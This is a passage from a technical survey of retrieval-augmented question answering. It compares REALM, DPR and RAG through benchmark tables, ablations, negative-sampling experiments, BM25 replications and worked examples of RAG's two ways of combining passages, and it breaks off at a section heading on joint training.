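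The computation needed to rebuild the index has continued to shape later work. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) reports that developers still either rebuild the index at intervals or freeze the passage encoder. Shorter intervals give better results, but many developers choose longer ones to save computation. *Revela* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains without an index. It keeps REALM's idea of training a retriever through word prediction, but each text can draw only on the others in its batch, which usually holds 16 texts, so the retriever never searches the full collection during training. On a benchmark for finding computer code, Revela scored 2.8 points higher than a supervised retriever with 7 billion parameters.

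### Results against ORQA and T5

The table gives exact match on the test sets, in percent, as Guu and colleagues report it.

| System | Parameters (millions) | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with BERT reader | 110 | 26.5 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| ORQA | 330 | 33.3 | 36.4 | 30.1 |
| T5-11B (no search) | 11,318 | 34.5 | 37.4 | Not tested |
| REALM, sentences from Wikipedia | 330 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 46.8 |
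| REALM, sentences from news | 330 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

REALM beat ORQA by 7.1 points on Natural Questions. The two systems are fine-tuned the same way, so better pretraining must account for nearly all of the gain. Pretraining on news sentences instead of Wikipedia's gave slightly better results on two datasets and worse results on CuratedTrec, so the pretraining text does not have to match the text being searched.

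The 5.9-point lead over T5-11B is a less even comparison. Guu and colleagues mention that T5 had also trained on SQuAD, an advantage REALM lacked, but a version of T5 trained only on unlabelled text did about as well. The difference in masking matters more, because T5-11B, unlike REALM, had not been specifically trained to predict masked names and dates. The best closed-book model tested by Roberts and colleagues did have this training, and it scored 35.2% on Natural Questions and 42.8% on WebQuestions. REALM still led it by 5.2 points on Natural Questions but trailed by 2.1 on WebQuestions.

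Parameter counts also understate REALM's size, since they leave out the text and the index it needs to answer questions. A 2020 competition instead measured the size of the whole system on disk. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, report that a T5 model with 3 billion parameters and the same masking took up 5.65 gigabytes and answered 28% of a new set of questions correctly. The best retrieval system under 6 gibibytes (about 6.4 gigabytes) reached 53.3%, after its developers pruned Wikipedia and compressed the index. Retrieval therefore kept its advantage even when the stored text counted towards the limit. REALM, with no size limit, scored 35.9% on the new questions.

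Other researchers reproduced most of the original results. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, obtained 38.8% on Natural Questions, 1.6 points below the published score, and matched the published score on WebQuestions. They also tested REALM, without fine-tuning, on Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test of facts. On items about people's dates of birth and places of birth and death, REALM was right 67.4% of the time and the larger version of BERT 10.5%. On items about everyday knowledge, typically something like what a raven can do, BERT scored 19.2% and REALM 4.8%. Agarwal and colleagues judged many of those items too vague even for people to answer, but searching Wikipedia would probably not help much with them anyway.

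### What the improvement came from

Guu and colleagues removed parts of REALM one at a time and measured the effect on the Natural Questions development set. They computed exact match for the fine-tuned system and recall at 5 for the retriever before fine-tuning.

| Version | Exact match | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, original reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
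| Original retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Neither (ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Random multi-word masks | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Random single-token masks | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Index 30 times staler | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Pretraining nearly tripled the retriever's recall. Replacing ORQA's retriever with the pretrained one adds 6.1 points of exact match, replacing its reader adds 4.0, and replacing both adds only 6.9, so the benefits largely overlap. The version with only the improved reader began fine-tuning with a retriever no better than ORQA's, so its gain must have come from the reader, which had either learned to use retrieved passages better or memorized more facts.

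With random single-token masks, recall still rose well above ORQA's, but exact match improved by just one point. Rebuilding the index 30 times less often, roughly every 15,000 steps, did more harm and left the system 2.6 points below ORQA, which had skipped this pretraining. The stale index must have damaged the reader too, because the version that combined the original retriever with REALM's reader had slightly lower recall but scored 6.6 points higher. Perhaps the reader received so many unhelpful passages that it learned to ignore them.

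Sachan and colleagues repeated the pretraining method with a T5 reader in place of BERT. The pretraining raised recall at 5 on the Natural Questions test set from 32.3% to 41.7% and recall at 20 from 50.6% to 59.8%. This confirms that the method improves retrieval, but the gain in recall at 5 was 9.4 points, compared with 24.6 for Guu and colleagues, probably because Sachan and colleagues started with a much stronger inverse cloze retriever. Even after the extra pretraining, recall at 20 was only about the same as BM25's.

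The benefit also depends on how many labelled examples are available afterwards. When Sachan and colleagues then trained their retriever on a small part of the labelled questions and passages, the version pretrained with masked names and dates stayed clearly ahead of the inverse cloze version, but the gap closed once they used more than about 40% of the data. With all of it, recall at 20 was 82.1% for one and 81.8% for the other. They concluded that masked pretraining is worth the heavy computation when there are a few hundred labelled examples, but that the inverse cloze task does equally well with thousands.

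### Undertrained at the last stage

REALM's pretraining used 80 processors, but its fine-tuning ran on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory and handled one question at a time. In *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021) suspected that this fine-tuning setup had limited REALM's performance. They started from the pretrained model and left its design unchanged. When they reran the original procedure, it scored 39.4% on the Natural Questions test set.

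They first looked for the bottleneck on the development questions. The right answer was available somewhere in the five passages for 63.3% of them, but the reader picked it out for only 35.6%. Searching deeper would also help, since recall rose from 63.9% with five passages to 80.7% with 100. They then made the following changes:

| Fine-tuning procedure | Exact match on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
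| Original procedure, repeated | 39.4 |
| Exact search, batches of 16, ten passages | 42.8 |
| The same, with labelled evidence | 43.2 |
| The same, reading 100 passages when answering | 44.8 |

The original system had searched the index only approximately. The larger batches ran on eight TPU cores and cut training from two days to 12 hours. Balachandran and colleagues introduced the changes in the second row together, so the effect of each is unknown. The labelled evidence came from paragraphs that Natural Questions annotators had marked as containing the answer. It corrected some accidental matches, such as a passage about startup companies that the original training had accepted for a question about where the idea of the unicorn came from. Yet the labels added only 0.4 points, so most of the shortfall came from too little computation rather than missing labels.

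These results change how REALM compares with its successors. DPR, which Karpukhin and colleagues trained on labelled passages, scored 41.5% on Natural Questions with a reader of similar size, 1.1 points above REALM's published score. With better fine-tuning and still no labelled passages, REALM scored 1.3 points higher than DPR. RAG scored 44.5% with a network about three times as large. The final version of REALM matched that score, but it used labelled evidence and 100 passages.

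Gaps this small are weak evidence of which design is better. One percentage point is only 36 test questions, and three runs of the original REALM procedure by different teams gave 40.4%, 39.4% and 38.8%. DPR also had room to improve. Sachan and colleagues judged its retriever undertrained, although their better-trained version raised recall at 20 only from 78.4% to 79.0%.

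## DPR: training the retriever separately on labelled passages

DPR (Dense Passage Retriever) is a search component that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on its own, using questions paired with passages that answer them. They then trained the reader on passages returned by the trained retriever. DPR did without the special pretraining and joint training used in ORQA and REALM, but its published score on Natural Questions was higher than theirs. RAG later took its retriever from DPR.

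### Pairs of questions and passages

Like ORQA's retriever, DPR has one BERT network for questions and one for passages, but it keeps all 768 numbers of each vector. The passages are 100-word stretches of Wikipedia with the article's title in front, 21,015,324 in all. Each training question x comes with one right passage z⁺ and a number of wrong ones, z⁻. Training minimizes

L = −log [exp s(x, z⁺) / (exp s(x, z⁺) + Σ exp s(x, z⁻))], summed over the wrong passages z⁻

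This is the loss from ORQA's inverse cloze task, with a real question in place of the removed sentence.

For Natural Questions and SQuAD, Karpukhin and colleagues searched their own collection for the passage that matched the annotators' paragraph and dropped the question if they could not find one. This left 58,880 of the 79,168 training questions in Natural Questions. For TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTrec they had only questions and answers, so they used BM25's highest-ranked passage that contained the answer string, and some of these must be accidental matches.

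The DPR team also trained a version for Natural Questions on passages chosen by BM25 instead of annotators, to test how much the human labels mattered. Recall at 20 on the development set fell only from 78.1% to 77.1%. DPR therefore needs a reasonable guess at the right passage, fixed before training starts, more than it needs human labels. In ORQA and REALM, by contrast, the passages rewarded during training can change as the retriever improves.

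With only 1,000 training pairs, DPR already beat BM25 on the Natural Questions development set, and it kept improving as the number of pairs grew to the full 58,880.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

Almost no passage in Wikipedia answers a given question, so the difficulty is choosing which wrong passages to train on. The choice that needs the least computation, as in the inverse cloze task, is to reuse the right passages for the other questions in the batch. These are called in-batch negatives. With 128 questions in a batch, each question has one right passage and 127 wrong ones, and one matrix multiplication gives all 16,384 scores between questions and passages.

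Most passages taken from other questions in the batch are too easy to reject, because a passage that answers one question rarely looks like an answer to another. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added one hard negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. For the question "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", BM25's top result is a passage about British Cycling that repeatedly mentions both countries but does not mention a sea. Training against such passages makes the retriever rely less on shared words alone. Each hard negative is also used as a wrong passage for the other questions in the batch, so in a batch of 128 questions, each question has 255 wrong passages.

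With this loss, training lowers each wrong passage's score in proportion to the probability the retriever gives it, so one hard negative can outweigh many easy ones. Suppose the right passage scores 10 and 127 easy passages score 2 each. The right passage then has a probability of 0.96 and the loss is 0.04, which leaves little to learn. Adding a hard negative that scores 9.5 cuts that probability to 0.61 and raises the loss to 0.50. The hard negative also receives 93% of the total reduction in wrong passages' scores.

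Karpukhin and colleagues compared several choices on the Natural Questions development set. The table gives recall in percent.

| Wrong passages for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 from BM25 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| 7 right passages of other questions, from the whole training set | 42.6 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 from the same batch | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
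| 31 from the same batch | 52.1 | 70.8 | 82.1 |
| 127 from the same batch | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| 31 from the same batch, 32 from BM25 | 65.0 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| 127 from the same batch, 128 from BM25 | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

At the largest batch size, the hard negatives raised recall at 5 by ten points but recall at 100 by less than two. They mostly help the retriever put the right passage near the top of a list that already contained it. They also matter more than batch size, since a batch of 32 with them did much better than a batch of 128 without them. A second BM25 negative per question did not help. It is less clear why seven passages from the same batch work so much better than seven from the whole training set. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that reusing passages within a batch creates more training pairs, but each question has seven wrong passages either way.

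### Accuracy against ORQA and REALM

When DPR was trained on Natural Questions alone, its top 20 passages contained the answer string for 78.4% of the test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. Karpukhin and colleagues' reader gives each retrieved passage a selection score and extracts the best span from the passage with the highest score. The table gives exact match on the test sets, in percent.

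| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with DPR's reader | 32.6 | 52.4 | 29.9 | 24.9 | 38.1 |
| ORQA | 33.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 30.1 | 20.2 |
| REALM (better of two versions) | 40.4 | Not tested | 40.7 | 46.8 | Not tested |
| DPR, trained on each dataset alone | 41.5 | 56.8 | 34.6 | 25.9 | 29.8 |
| DPR, trained on all but SQuAD | 41.5 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 24.1 |

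DPR did best where it had tens of thousands of training pairs. On WebQuestions and CuratedTrec, with 2,474 and 1,125 usable pairs, it fell behind both systems with special pretraining, and it overtook them only when it was also trained on data from the larger datasets. Karpukhin and colleagues concluded that the extra pretraining is probably useful only when the training set is small, which agrees with what Sachan and colleagues later found about masked names and dates.

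### The test of joint training

Comparing DPR with ORQA cannot show whether joint training helps, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore trained a joint version of their own system on Natural Questions. They started with a DPR question encoder already trained on labelled passages and a reader with BERT's original weights. They froze the passage encoder, as in ORQA, and updated the question encoder and reader together. For each question, the retriever's part of the loss covered 1,600 passages, made up of the top 100 for each of the 16 questions in the batch.

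The joint version scored 39.8% exact match. In the main text of the paper, Karpukhin and colleagues present this as a loss to the separately trained system, which scored 41.5%. But the 41.5% comes from the test set. According to the paper's appendix, the 39.8% comes from the development set, where the separately trained system also scored 39.8%, so the two systems tied.

The test is also narrow. The question encoder had already learned most of what it could from the labels, and the passage encoder was fixed. Sachan and colleagues updated the passage encoder of a similar system and gained 1.3 points of recall at 5. The experiment shows that ORQA-style joint training adds nothing once a retriever has learned from labelled passages, but it does not cover joint training without labels or joint pretraining like REALM's.

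The 8.2-point gap between DPR and ORQA is also weak evidence against joint training. The number of passages each reader saw explains little of it. DPR's reader did best on Natural Questions with 50 passages, while ORQA's read five, but DPR still scored 40.8% with ten, which contain about as much text as ORQA's five. The quality of the reader seems to matter more. With BM25's passages, Karpukhin and colleagues' reader scored 6.1 points higher than Lee and colleagues' had, so much of DPR's lead could come from a better-trained reader. REALM also overtook DPR once Balachandran and colleagues had improved its fine-tuning. DPR's main advantage was that it reached about the same accuracy with a much simpler method, which built its index only once. Later end-to-end methods reopened the question of which approach is more accurate.

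### A stronger BM25

In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) wrote new code to run the trained networks that Karpukhin and colleagues had released. They reproduced DPR's own results to within half a point, but their BM25 results differed by more. The table shows recall at 20 on the test sets, using the version of DPR trained on all the datasets except SQuAD.

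| Dataset | DPR, original | DPR, replication | BM25, original | BM25, replication | Both combined, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.4 | 79.5 | 59.1 | 62.9 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.8 | 78.9 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 75.0 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTrec | 89.1 | 88.8 | 70.9 | 80.7 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 51.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 75.1 |

DPR's lead over BM25 on TriviaQA shrank from about 12 points to 2.5. Ma and colleagues could not find out why, because the original BM25 code was not public. Such differences are still common. *The Fusion Tax*, published in October 2026, ran several versions of BM25 on the same seven collections. On one of them, about COVID-19, BM25 scored 0.656 with a standard search toolkit and 0.459 with a popular Python package, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking relevant results near the top. Qwen3-Embedding,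 a dense retriever from 2025, scored 0.892 on that collection, so newer retrievers can beat even a well-built BM25 by a wide margin.

The stronger BM25 baseline also changed the comparison of answers. With BM25's passages, DPR's reader now scored 36.3% on Natural Questions, 3 points above ORQA, although BM25 requires no training. On TriviaQA, it scored 58.8% with BM25's passages and 57.5% with DPR's. These figures may understate BM25, because the readers were trained on passages that DPR retrieved.

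Karpukhin and colleagues had found little benefit in adding BM25's scores to DPR's, but Ma and colleagues found that it raised recall at 20 by about three points on average. The two methods find very different passages, and their top 20 lists on Natural Questions typically had only about two in common. Better recall did not always produce better answers. On Natural Questions, the combination raised recall at 20 by three points, but exact match stayed at 41.2%.

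### Simple questions about rare names

Karpukhin and colleagues noticed that DPR sometimes failed to match an unusual name. When the question was who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, DPR returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl. BM25 matched the name and found the right passage.

Christopher Sciavolino and colleagues tested this weakness systematically in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They took 24 kinds of fact from Wikidata and converted up to 1,000 facts of each kind into questions with a fixed wording, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The table gives recall at 20 in percent, and its first row is the average over all 24 kinds.

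| Question | DPR | DPR, four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 kinds | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is [name] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Who is [name]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| What is the capital of [name]? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |

REALM also did much worse than BM25, so joint pretraining on masked names had not removed the problem. Sciavolino and colleagues sorted the questions by how many Wikipedia links point to the person or thing asked about. DPR did well on the most linked names but got rapidly worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was affected much less. DPR also did better on names that had appeared in its training questions.

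Training DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace questions, none of which contained any word from a name in the test questions, closed the gap by raising its recall on birthplaces from 25.4% to 73.9%. But the same training cut its recall on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its average recall over all 24 kinds of question reached only 56.2%. Mixing in the original training data restored some of the lost recall on Natural Questions but removed much of the gain on birthplaces.

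Most of the improvement came from the passage encoder. Updating it alone gave 72.8% on birthplaces, compared with 45.4% for updating the question encoder alone. Before the extra training, the passages that answer birthplace questions sat close together in the vector space, so it was hard to match a question to the right one. This counts against ORQA's frozen passage encoder. The result is compatible with the finding of Wikum and colleagues that frozen indexes nearly always allow good retrieval, because a suitable query vector can exist and still be hard for an encoder to learn when the passages are crowded together.

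The weakness is not inherent in dense vectors, either. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes a dense retriever trained to imitate BM25's rankings. Without any training on these questions, it reached 68.4% recall at 20, close to BM25's 70.8% and far above DPR's 56.6%. These averages count every question equally, so they differ slightly from those above. Joining its vectors to DPR's gave 73.6%, about the same as DPR and BM25 together. However, *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) still cites less common names as a known difficulty for dense retrievers.

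### One vector for each document

A more general criticism is that a single vector cannot represent everything a search might need. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to go with their mathematical bound on vector length. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles of invented people, each listing nearly 50 things the person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. The correct profiles all come from a group of 46 people. The researchers chose 46 because that many people form 1,035 pairs, so almost every pair is the answer to some query.

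A person with a search box could do the task easily, and BM25 came close to a perfect score. For recent dense retrievers, recall (the fraction of the right documents that the search returns) stayed below 20% even in the top 100 results. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a news summary of the work, gives 19% for the best of them, Promptriever, which has 8 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers. But BM25's success depends on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a 46-document version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and that of Qwen3-Embedding by 38.9%. Bracher (2026), in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, kept LIMIT's original wording but made the test slightly harder by adding simple misleading documents, and BM25 then found only 21% of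 the right documents in its top two results.

Weller and colleagues blamed the failure of dense retrievers mainly on vector length. To find the best possible case, they adjusted vectors directly, without using text, until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimated that vectors of 768 numbers, like DPR's, can do this for at most 1.7 million documents, a twelfth the size of DPR's index.

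Several replies in 2026 rejected this explanation. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each query has at most k right documents, vectors of 2k + 1 numbers are enough for a collection of any size, which means five numbers for LIMIT. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) also proves that the necessary length depends only on k. Weller and colleagues accept this in a revision of their paper, but object that such vectors would need unlimited numerical precision, because the right documents may score higher than the others by a vanishingly small margin.

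Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that when the margin must be as wide as possible, the length of the vectors has to grow in proportion to k · log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. Doubling the collection therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length, which helps explain how DPR can search some 20 million passages with 768 numbers each. They also found that the training loss Weller and colleagues had used, which is of the same type as DPR's, needed far longer vectors than a different loss did. The limit of 1.7 million documents may therefore have as much to do with the training method as with the vectors.

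If length is not the obstacle, training on similar data should help, but the results depend on the set-up. Weller and colleagues trained a dense retriever on queries about other things people might like, and recall at 10 never rose above 2.8%. S and colleagues split LIMIT's own queries at random into training and test sets, and recall at 10 rose from about 1% to about 40%. The random split is probably easier, because the same 46 people are the answers in both sets. Training on LIMIT-like data also harmed ordinary search, reducing recall on MS MARCO, a large web search dataset, by more than 40%.

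The remedy with the best results so far is the multi-vector retriever, which keeps a vector for every word piece. It compares each piece of the query with every piece of the document and adds up the best matches. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, a multi-vector retriever trained on part of LIMIT found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries, compared with 6.8% for a single-vector retriever based on Qwen3. In experiments by S and colleagues, training reduced multi-vector retrievers' recall on MS MARCO by only about 1%. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for some specially constructed collections, single vectors must be exponentially large to rank documents correctly, while multi-vector representations stay manageable. However, multi-vector retrievers need a larger index and take longer to score documents.

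LIMIT is a harsher test than factual question answering, where one good passage is usually enough and the retriever doesn't have to be able to return every possible pair of passages. The questions about rare names are closer to what people ask systems like DPR, and on those questions, combining dense retrieval with word matching recovers most of what dense retrieval alone loses.

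## RAG: adding a text generator and summing over passages

Lewis and colleagues published RAG (Retrieval-Augmented Generation) in 2020. It starts with DPR's trained retriever and adds a reader that writes its own answers, whereas ORQA, REALM and DPR could only copy short spans of text from a passage. RAG can also write questions and check facts, and it learns each task from pairs of inputs and outputs. Cao and colleagues point out that people now use the name more often for the general practice of retrieving text and giving it to a language model than for this model.

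### One recipe for several tasks

The reader is BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, pretrained to restore damaged text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. RAG joins the question and a retrieved passage into a single input for BART.

Facebook AI's 2020 announcement of the model, *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gives the example "When did the first mammal appear on Earth?" The retriever might return passages from the articles "Mammal", "History of Earth" and "Evolution of Mammals". BART makes a separate prediction from each passage, and RAG adds up the predictions, which Facebook AI calls late fusion. Each passage has a known weight in the total, so training can use errors in the result to adjust the retriever.

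The same procedure covers four kinds of task:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | A question | A short answer |
| MS MARCO | A question | An answer in a full sentence |
| Jeopardy clues | An answer, such as "The World Cup" | A clue that leads to it |
| FEVER (fact checking) | A claim, such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" | Supported, refuted or not enough information |

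A generator can also learn from more passages than a span extractor. ORQA gave credit only to passages that contained the answer string. In RAG, a passage that only hints at the answer still gets credit if it makes BART more likely to generate that answer. RAG sometimes answers correctly even when no retrieved passage contains the answer.

RAG still used string matching to choose training answers for two datasets. TriviaQA lists many acceptable answers for some questions, including emoji and odd spellings, so Lewis and colleagues dropped any answer that did not occur in the top 1,000 passages. CuratedTrec gives its answers as search patterns, so they trained on whichever string matched the pattern most often in the top 1,000 passages.

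### What is trained and what stays fixed

| Part | Size | Starting point | Updated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question encoder | 110 million parameters | DPR | Yes |
| Passage encoder | 110 million parameters | DPR | No |
| Index | 21 million passages | Built once with DPR's passage encoder | No |
| BART | 406 million parameters | General pretraining | Yes |

Training raises the marginal likelihood of the right output, summed over the top five or ten passages. Lewis and colleagues describe this as joint training without direct supervision on what to retrieve. That is true of this stage, but RAG started with DPR's retriever, which had already been trained on questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, each paired with a passage. RAG therefore avoided the cold-start problem that ORQA and REALM had to overcome, and its results do not show that joint training could have produced a good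 retriever from questions and answers alone.

Starting with pretrained components also saved a lot of computation. RAG was trained on eight graphics processors, while REALM's pretraining used 80 processors. RAG's index needed about 100 gigabytes of CPU memory, later reduced to 36 gigabytes by compression.

A reviewer of Lewis and colleagues' paper called RAG in some sense "the encoder-decoder version of the REALM model". In their *NeurIPS Rebuttal for "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks"* (2020), the developers agreed that one of RAG's two versions, RAG-Sequence, was similar to REALM, but said that the other, RAG-Token, was new. NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, named limited novelty as its main weakness in the final assessment, and accepted it for its strong results and likely practical value.

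### Two ways to add up the passages

RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage is responsible for the whole output. It works out the probability of the complete output under each passage, and then takes the weighted sum:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), with the product over the tokens yᵢ inside the sum over the top passages z

RAG-Token lets a different passage account for each token. It takes the weighted sum for every token first, and then multiplies the results:

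p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), with the sum over the top passages inside the product over the tokens

Both versions search only once, using the input, so the passage weights p(z | x) stay the same throughout the output. Suppose that an answer has two tokens and the retriever returns two passages:

| Passage | Weight | Probability of first token | Probability of second token | Probability of both |
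|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 0.118.

RAG-Token gives it (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8), which is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236.

RAG-Token's figure is twice as high because each passage supports only one of the tokens. Multiplying out its two brackets gives four terms, one for each way of assigning the tokens to passages. The largest term takes the first token from passage 1 and the second from passage 2, and contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.173. RAG-Sequence has no such term because each of its terms uses one passage for the whole answer.

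The order reverses when one passage supports the whole answer. If passage 1 gave both tokens a probability of 0.9 and passage 2 gave both 0.1, the answer's probability would be 0.49 under RAG-Sequence and 0.34 under RAG-Token. For a two-token answer, the RAG-Sequence probability minus the RAG-Token probability is exactly the covariance of the token probabilities across the passages. RAG-Sequence therefore favours answers that one passage supports throughout. RAG-Token can combine facts from several passages, but it could also combine facts that do not belong together, such as one person's birthplace and another's profession. BART can avoid some of these mistakes because it conditions each token on the ones before it.

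The shared weights limit what the retriever can learn from such an answer. If we apply REALM's formula to each token in the first example, the first token pushes passage 1's score up by 0.27 and the second pushes it down by 0.44. RAG-Token needs both passages, but its retriever can give one more weight only by giving the other less.

### A clue about Hemingway

Lewis and colleagues give an example of RAG-Token combining information from two passages in one Jeopardy clue. Given the input "Hemingway" and five retrieved passages, the model generated a clue about the author of both *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. One passage mentioned the first novel and another mentioned the second.

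To see which passage mattered for each word, the RAG researchers calculated each passage's share of the word's total probability. In the two-token example, passage 1's share is 87% (0.54 out of 0.62) for the first token and 16% (0.06 out of 0.38) for the second. For the Hemingway clue, the passage on *The Sun Also Rises* had a high share at the word "Sun", and the passage on *A Farewell to Arms* did at the start of that title.

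After the first token of each title, the shares evened out, suggesting that BART could complete the title without the passages. Lewis and colleagues tested this by giving BART only the beginning of the clue. From "The Sun" it completed the title correctly, but then repeated that title where a second one belonged. When they gave it the clue up to the "A" of the second title, it produced *A Farewell to Arms*. BART had stored both titles in its weights, and the passages helped it produce the right one at the right point. This is one chosen example, so it illustrates how the two kinds of memory can work together but doesn't show how often they do.

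### Finding the most probable output

The formulas score a given output, but RAG also has to find a high-scoring one, and it cannot try every possible text. Generators commonly use beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps only the most probable at each step.

RAG-Token can use beam search directly because it produces a single next-token distribution at each step, as an ordinary generator does. It computes this distribution by averaging the next-token probabilities given each retrieved passage, weighted by the retriever's probability for that passage.

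RAG-Sequence cannot, because its total does not break down into one probability per token. It runs a separate search for each passage, collects the outputs as candidates, and adds up each candidate's probability across the passages. Some candidates will have turned up in the search for one passage but not in the search for another. Lewis and colleagues handle these gaps in two ways:

1. Thorough decoding runs BART again to find the candidate's probability under each passage whose search missed it.
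2. Fast decoding treats the missing probabilities as zero.

The choice between fast and thorough decoding can change the answer. Suppose passage 1, with a weight of 0.6, gives candidate A a probability of 0.5 and candidate B 0.3, but its search keeps only A. Passage 2, with a weight of 0.4, gives A 0.05 and B 0.6, and its search keeps only B. Fast decoding counts the missing probabilities as zero, so A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.24, and the answer is A. Thorough decoding computes them, which raises A to 0.32 and B to 0.42, and the answer is B.

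For factual questions, Lewis and colleagues used thorough decoding with 50 passages and kept only the most probable token at each step, since beam search did not improve the results. This produces at most 50 candidates, but scoring each one under the 49 other passages can take up to 2,450 additional runs of the generator, which is practical only because the answers are short. For clues and full sentences, they used fast decoding with ten passages, and thorough decoding did not improve the results.

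### Results on questions, clues and claims

The table gives the exact-match scores, in percent, that Lewis and colleagues report on the test sets. TriviaQA has two columns because researchers tested closed-book models on its official Wikipedia test set, while most retrieval research used a different split.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec | TriviaQA, standard split | TriviaQA, official test |
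|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 56.8 | 68.0 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 66.1 |
| DPR | 41.5 | 41.1 | 50.6 | 57.9 | Not tested |
| REALM | 40.4 | 40.7 | 46.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| T5-11B with masked names and dates | 36.6 | 44.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 60.5 |

RAG had the best score on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and CuratedTrec, but DPR scored higher on the standard TriviaQA split, 57.9% to 56.8%. In the DPR row of the results table, the Natural Questions figure is for DPR alone, while the other three are for DPR combined with BM25. On its own, DPR scored 56.8% on TriviaQA, the same as RAG-Sequence, and 42.4% on WebQuestions.

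RAG's lead over T5 is clearer evidence for retrieval than its lead over DPR. A T5 model with 770 million parameters, close to RAG's 626 million, scored only 28.9% on Natural Questions. RAG's generator, BART, is almost four times the size of DPR's reader, which makes it harder to tell why RAG outperformed DPR.

RAG-Sequence did slightly better than RAG-Token on most of these datasets, which fits the formulas, since one passage usually contains all of a short answer. RAG-Sequence also kept improving with more passages, up to the 50 that Lewis and colleagues tried, while RAG-Token did best with about ten.

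RAG-Token did best at writing Jeopardy clues, which often combine two facts. It scored 22.2 on a measure of word overlap with the real clue that gives extra weight to names, compared with 21.4 for RAG-Sequence and 19.7 for BART alone. Human raters also judged its clues factual more often than BART's. RAG-Sequence's clues were the most varied of the three models', with 53.8% of their three-word sequences distinct, compared with 46.8% for RAG-Token and 32.4% for BART. In clues written by people, 90.0% were distinct.

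On MS MARCO, RAG-Sequence scored 40.8 and BART 38.2 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text. The best system scored 49.8, but it received passages that human annotators had used to write the answers. RAG retrieved passages only from Wikipedia, which cannot answer a question such as "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?"

For FEVER claims, the output is a single label, so the two versions of RAG are identical. With three possible labels, RAG classified 72.5% of claims correctly, compared with 64.0% for BART alone and 76.8% for the best system, which was trained on labelled evidence. With only two labels, supported and refuted, RAG reached 89.5%. A classifier given the correct evidence sentences reached 92.2%, so having to find its own evidence lowered RAG's accuracy by at most a few points.

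### How much joint training contributed

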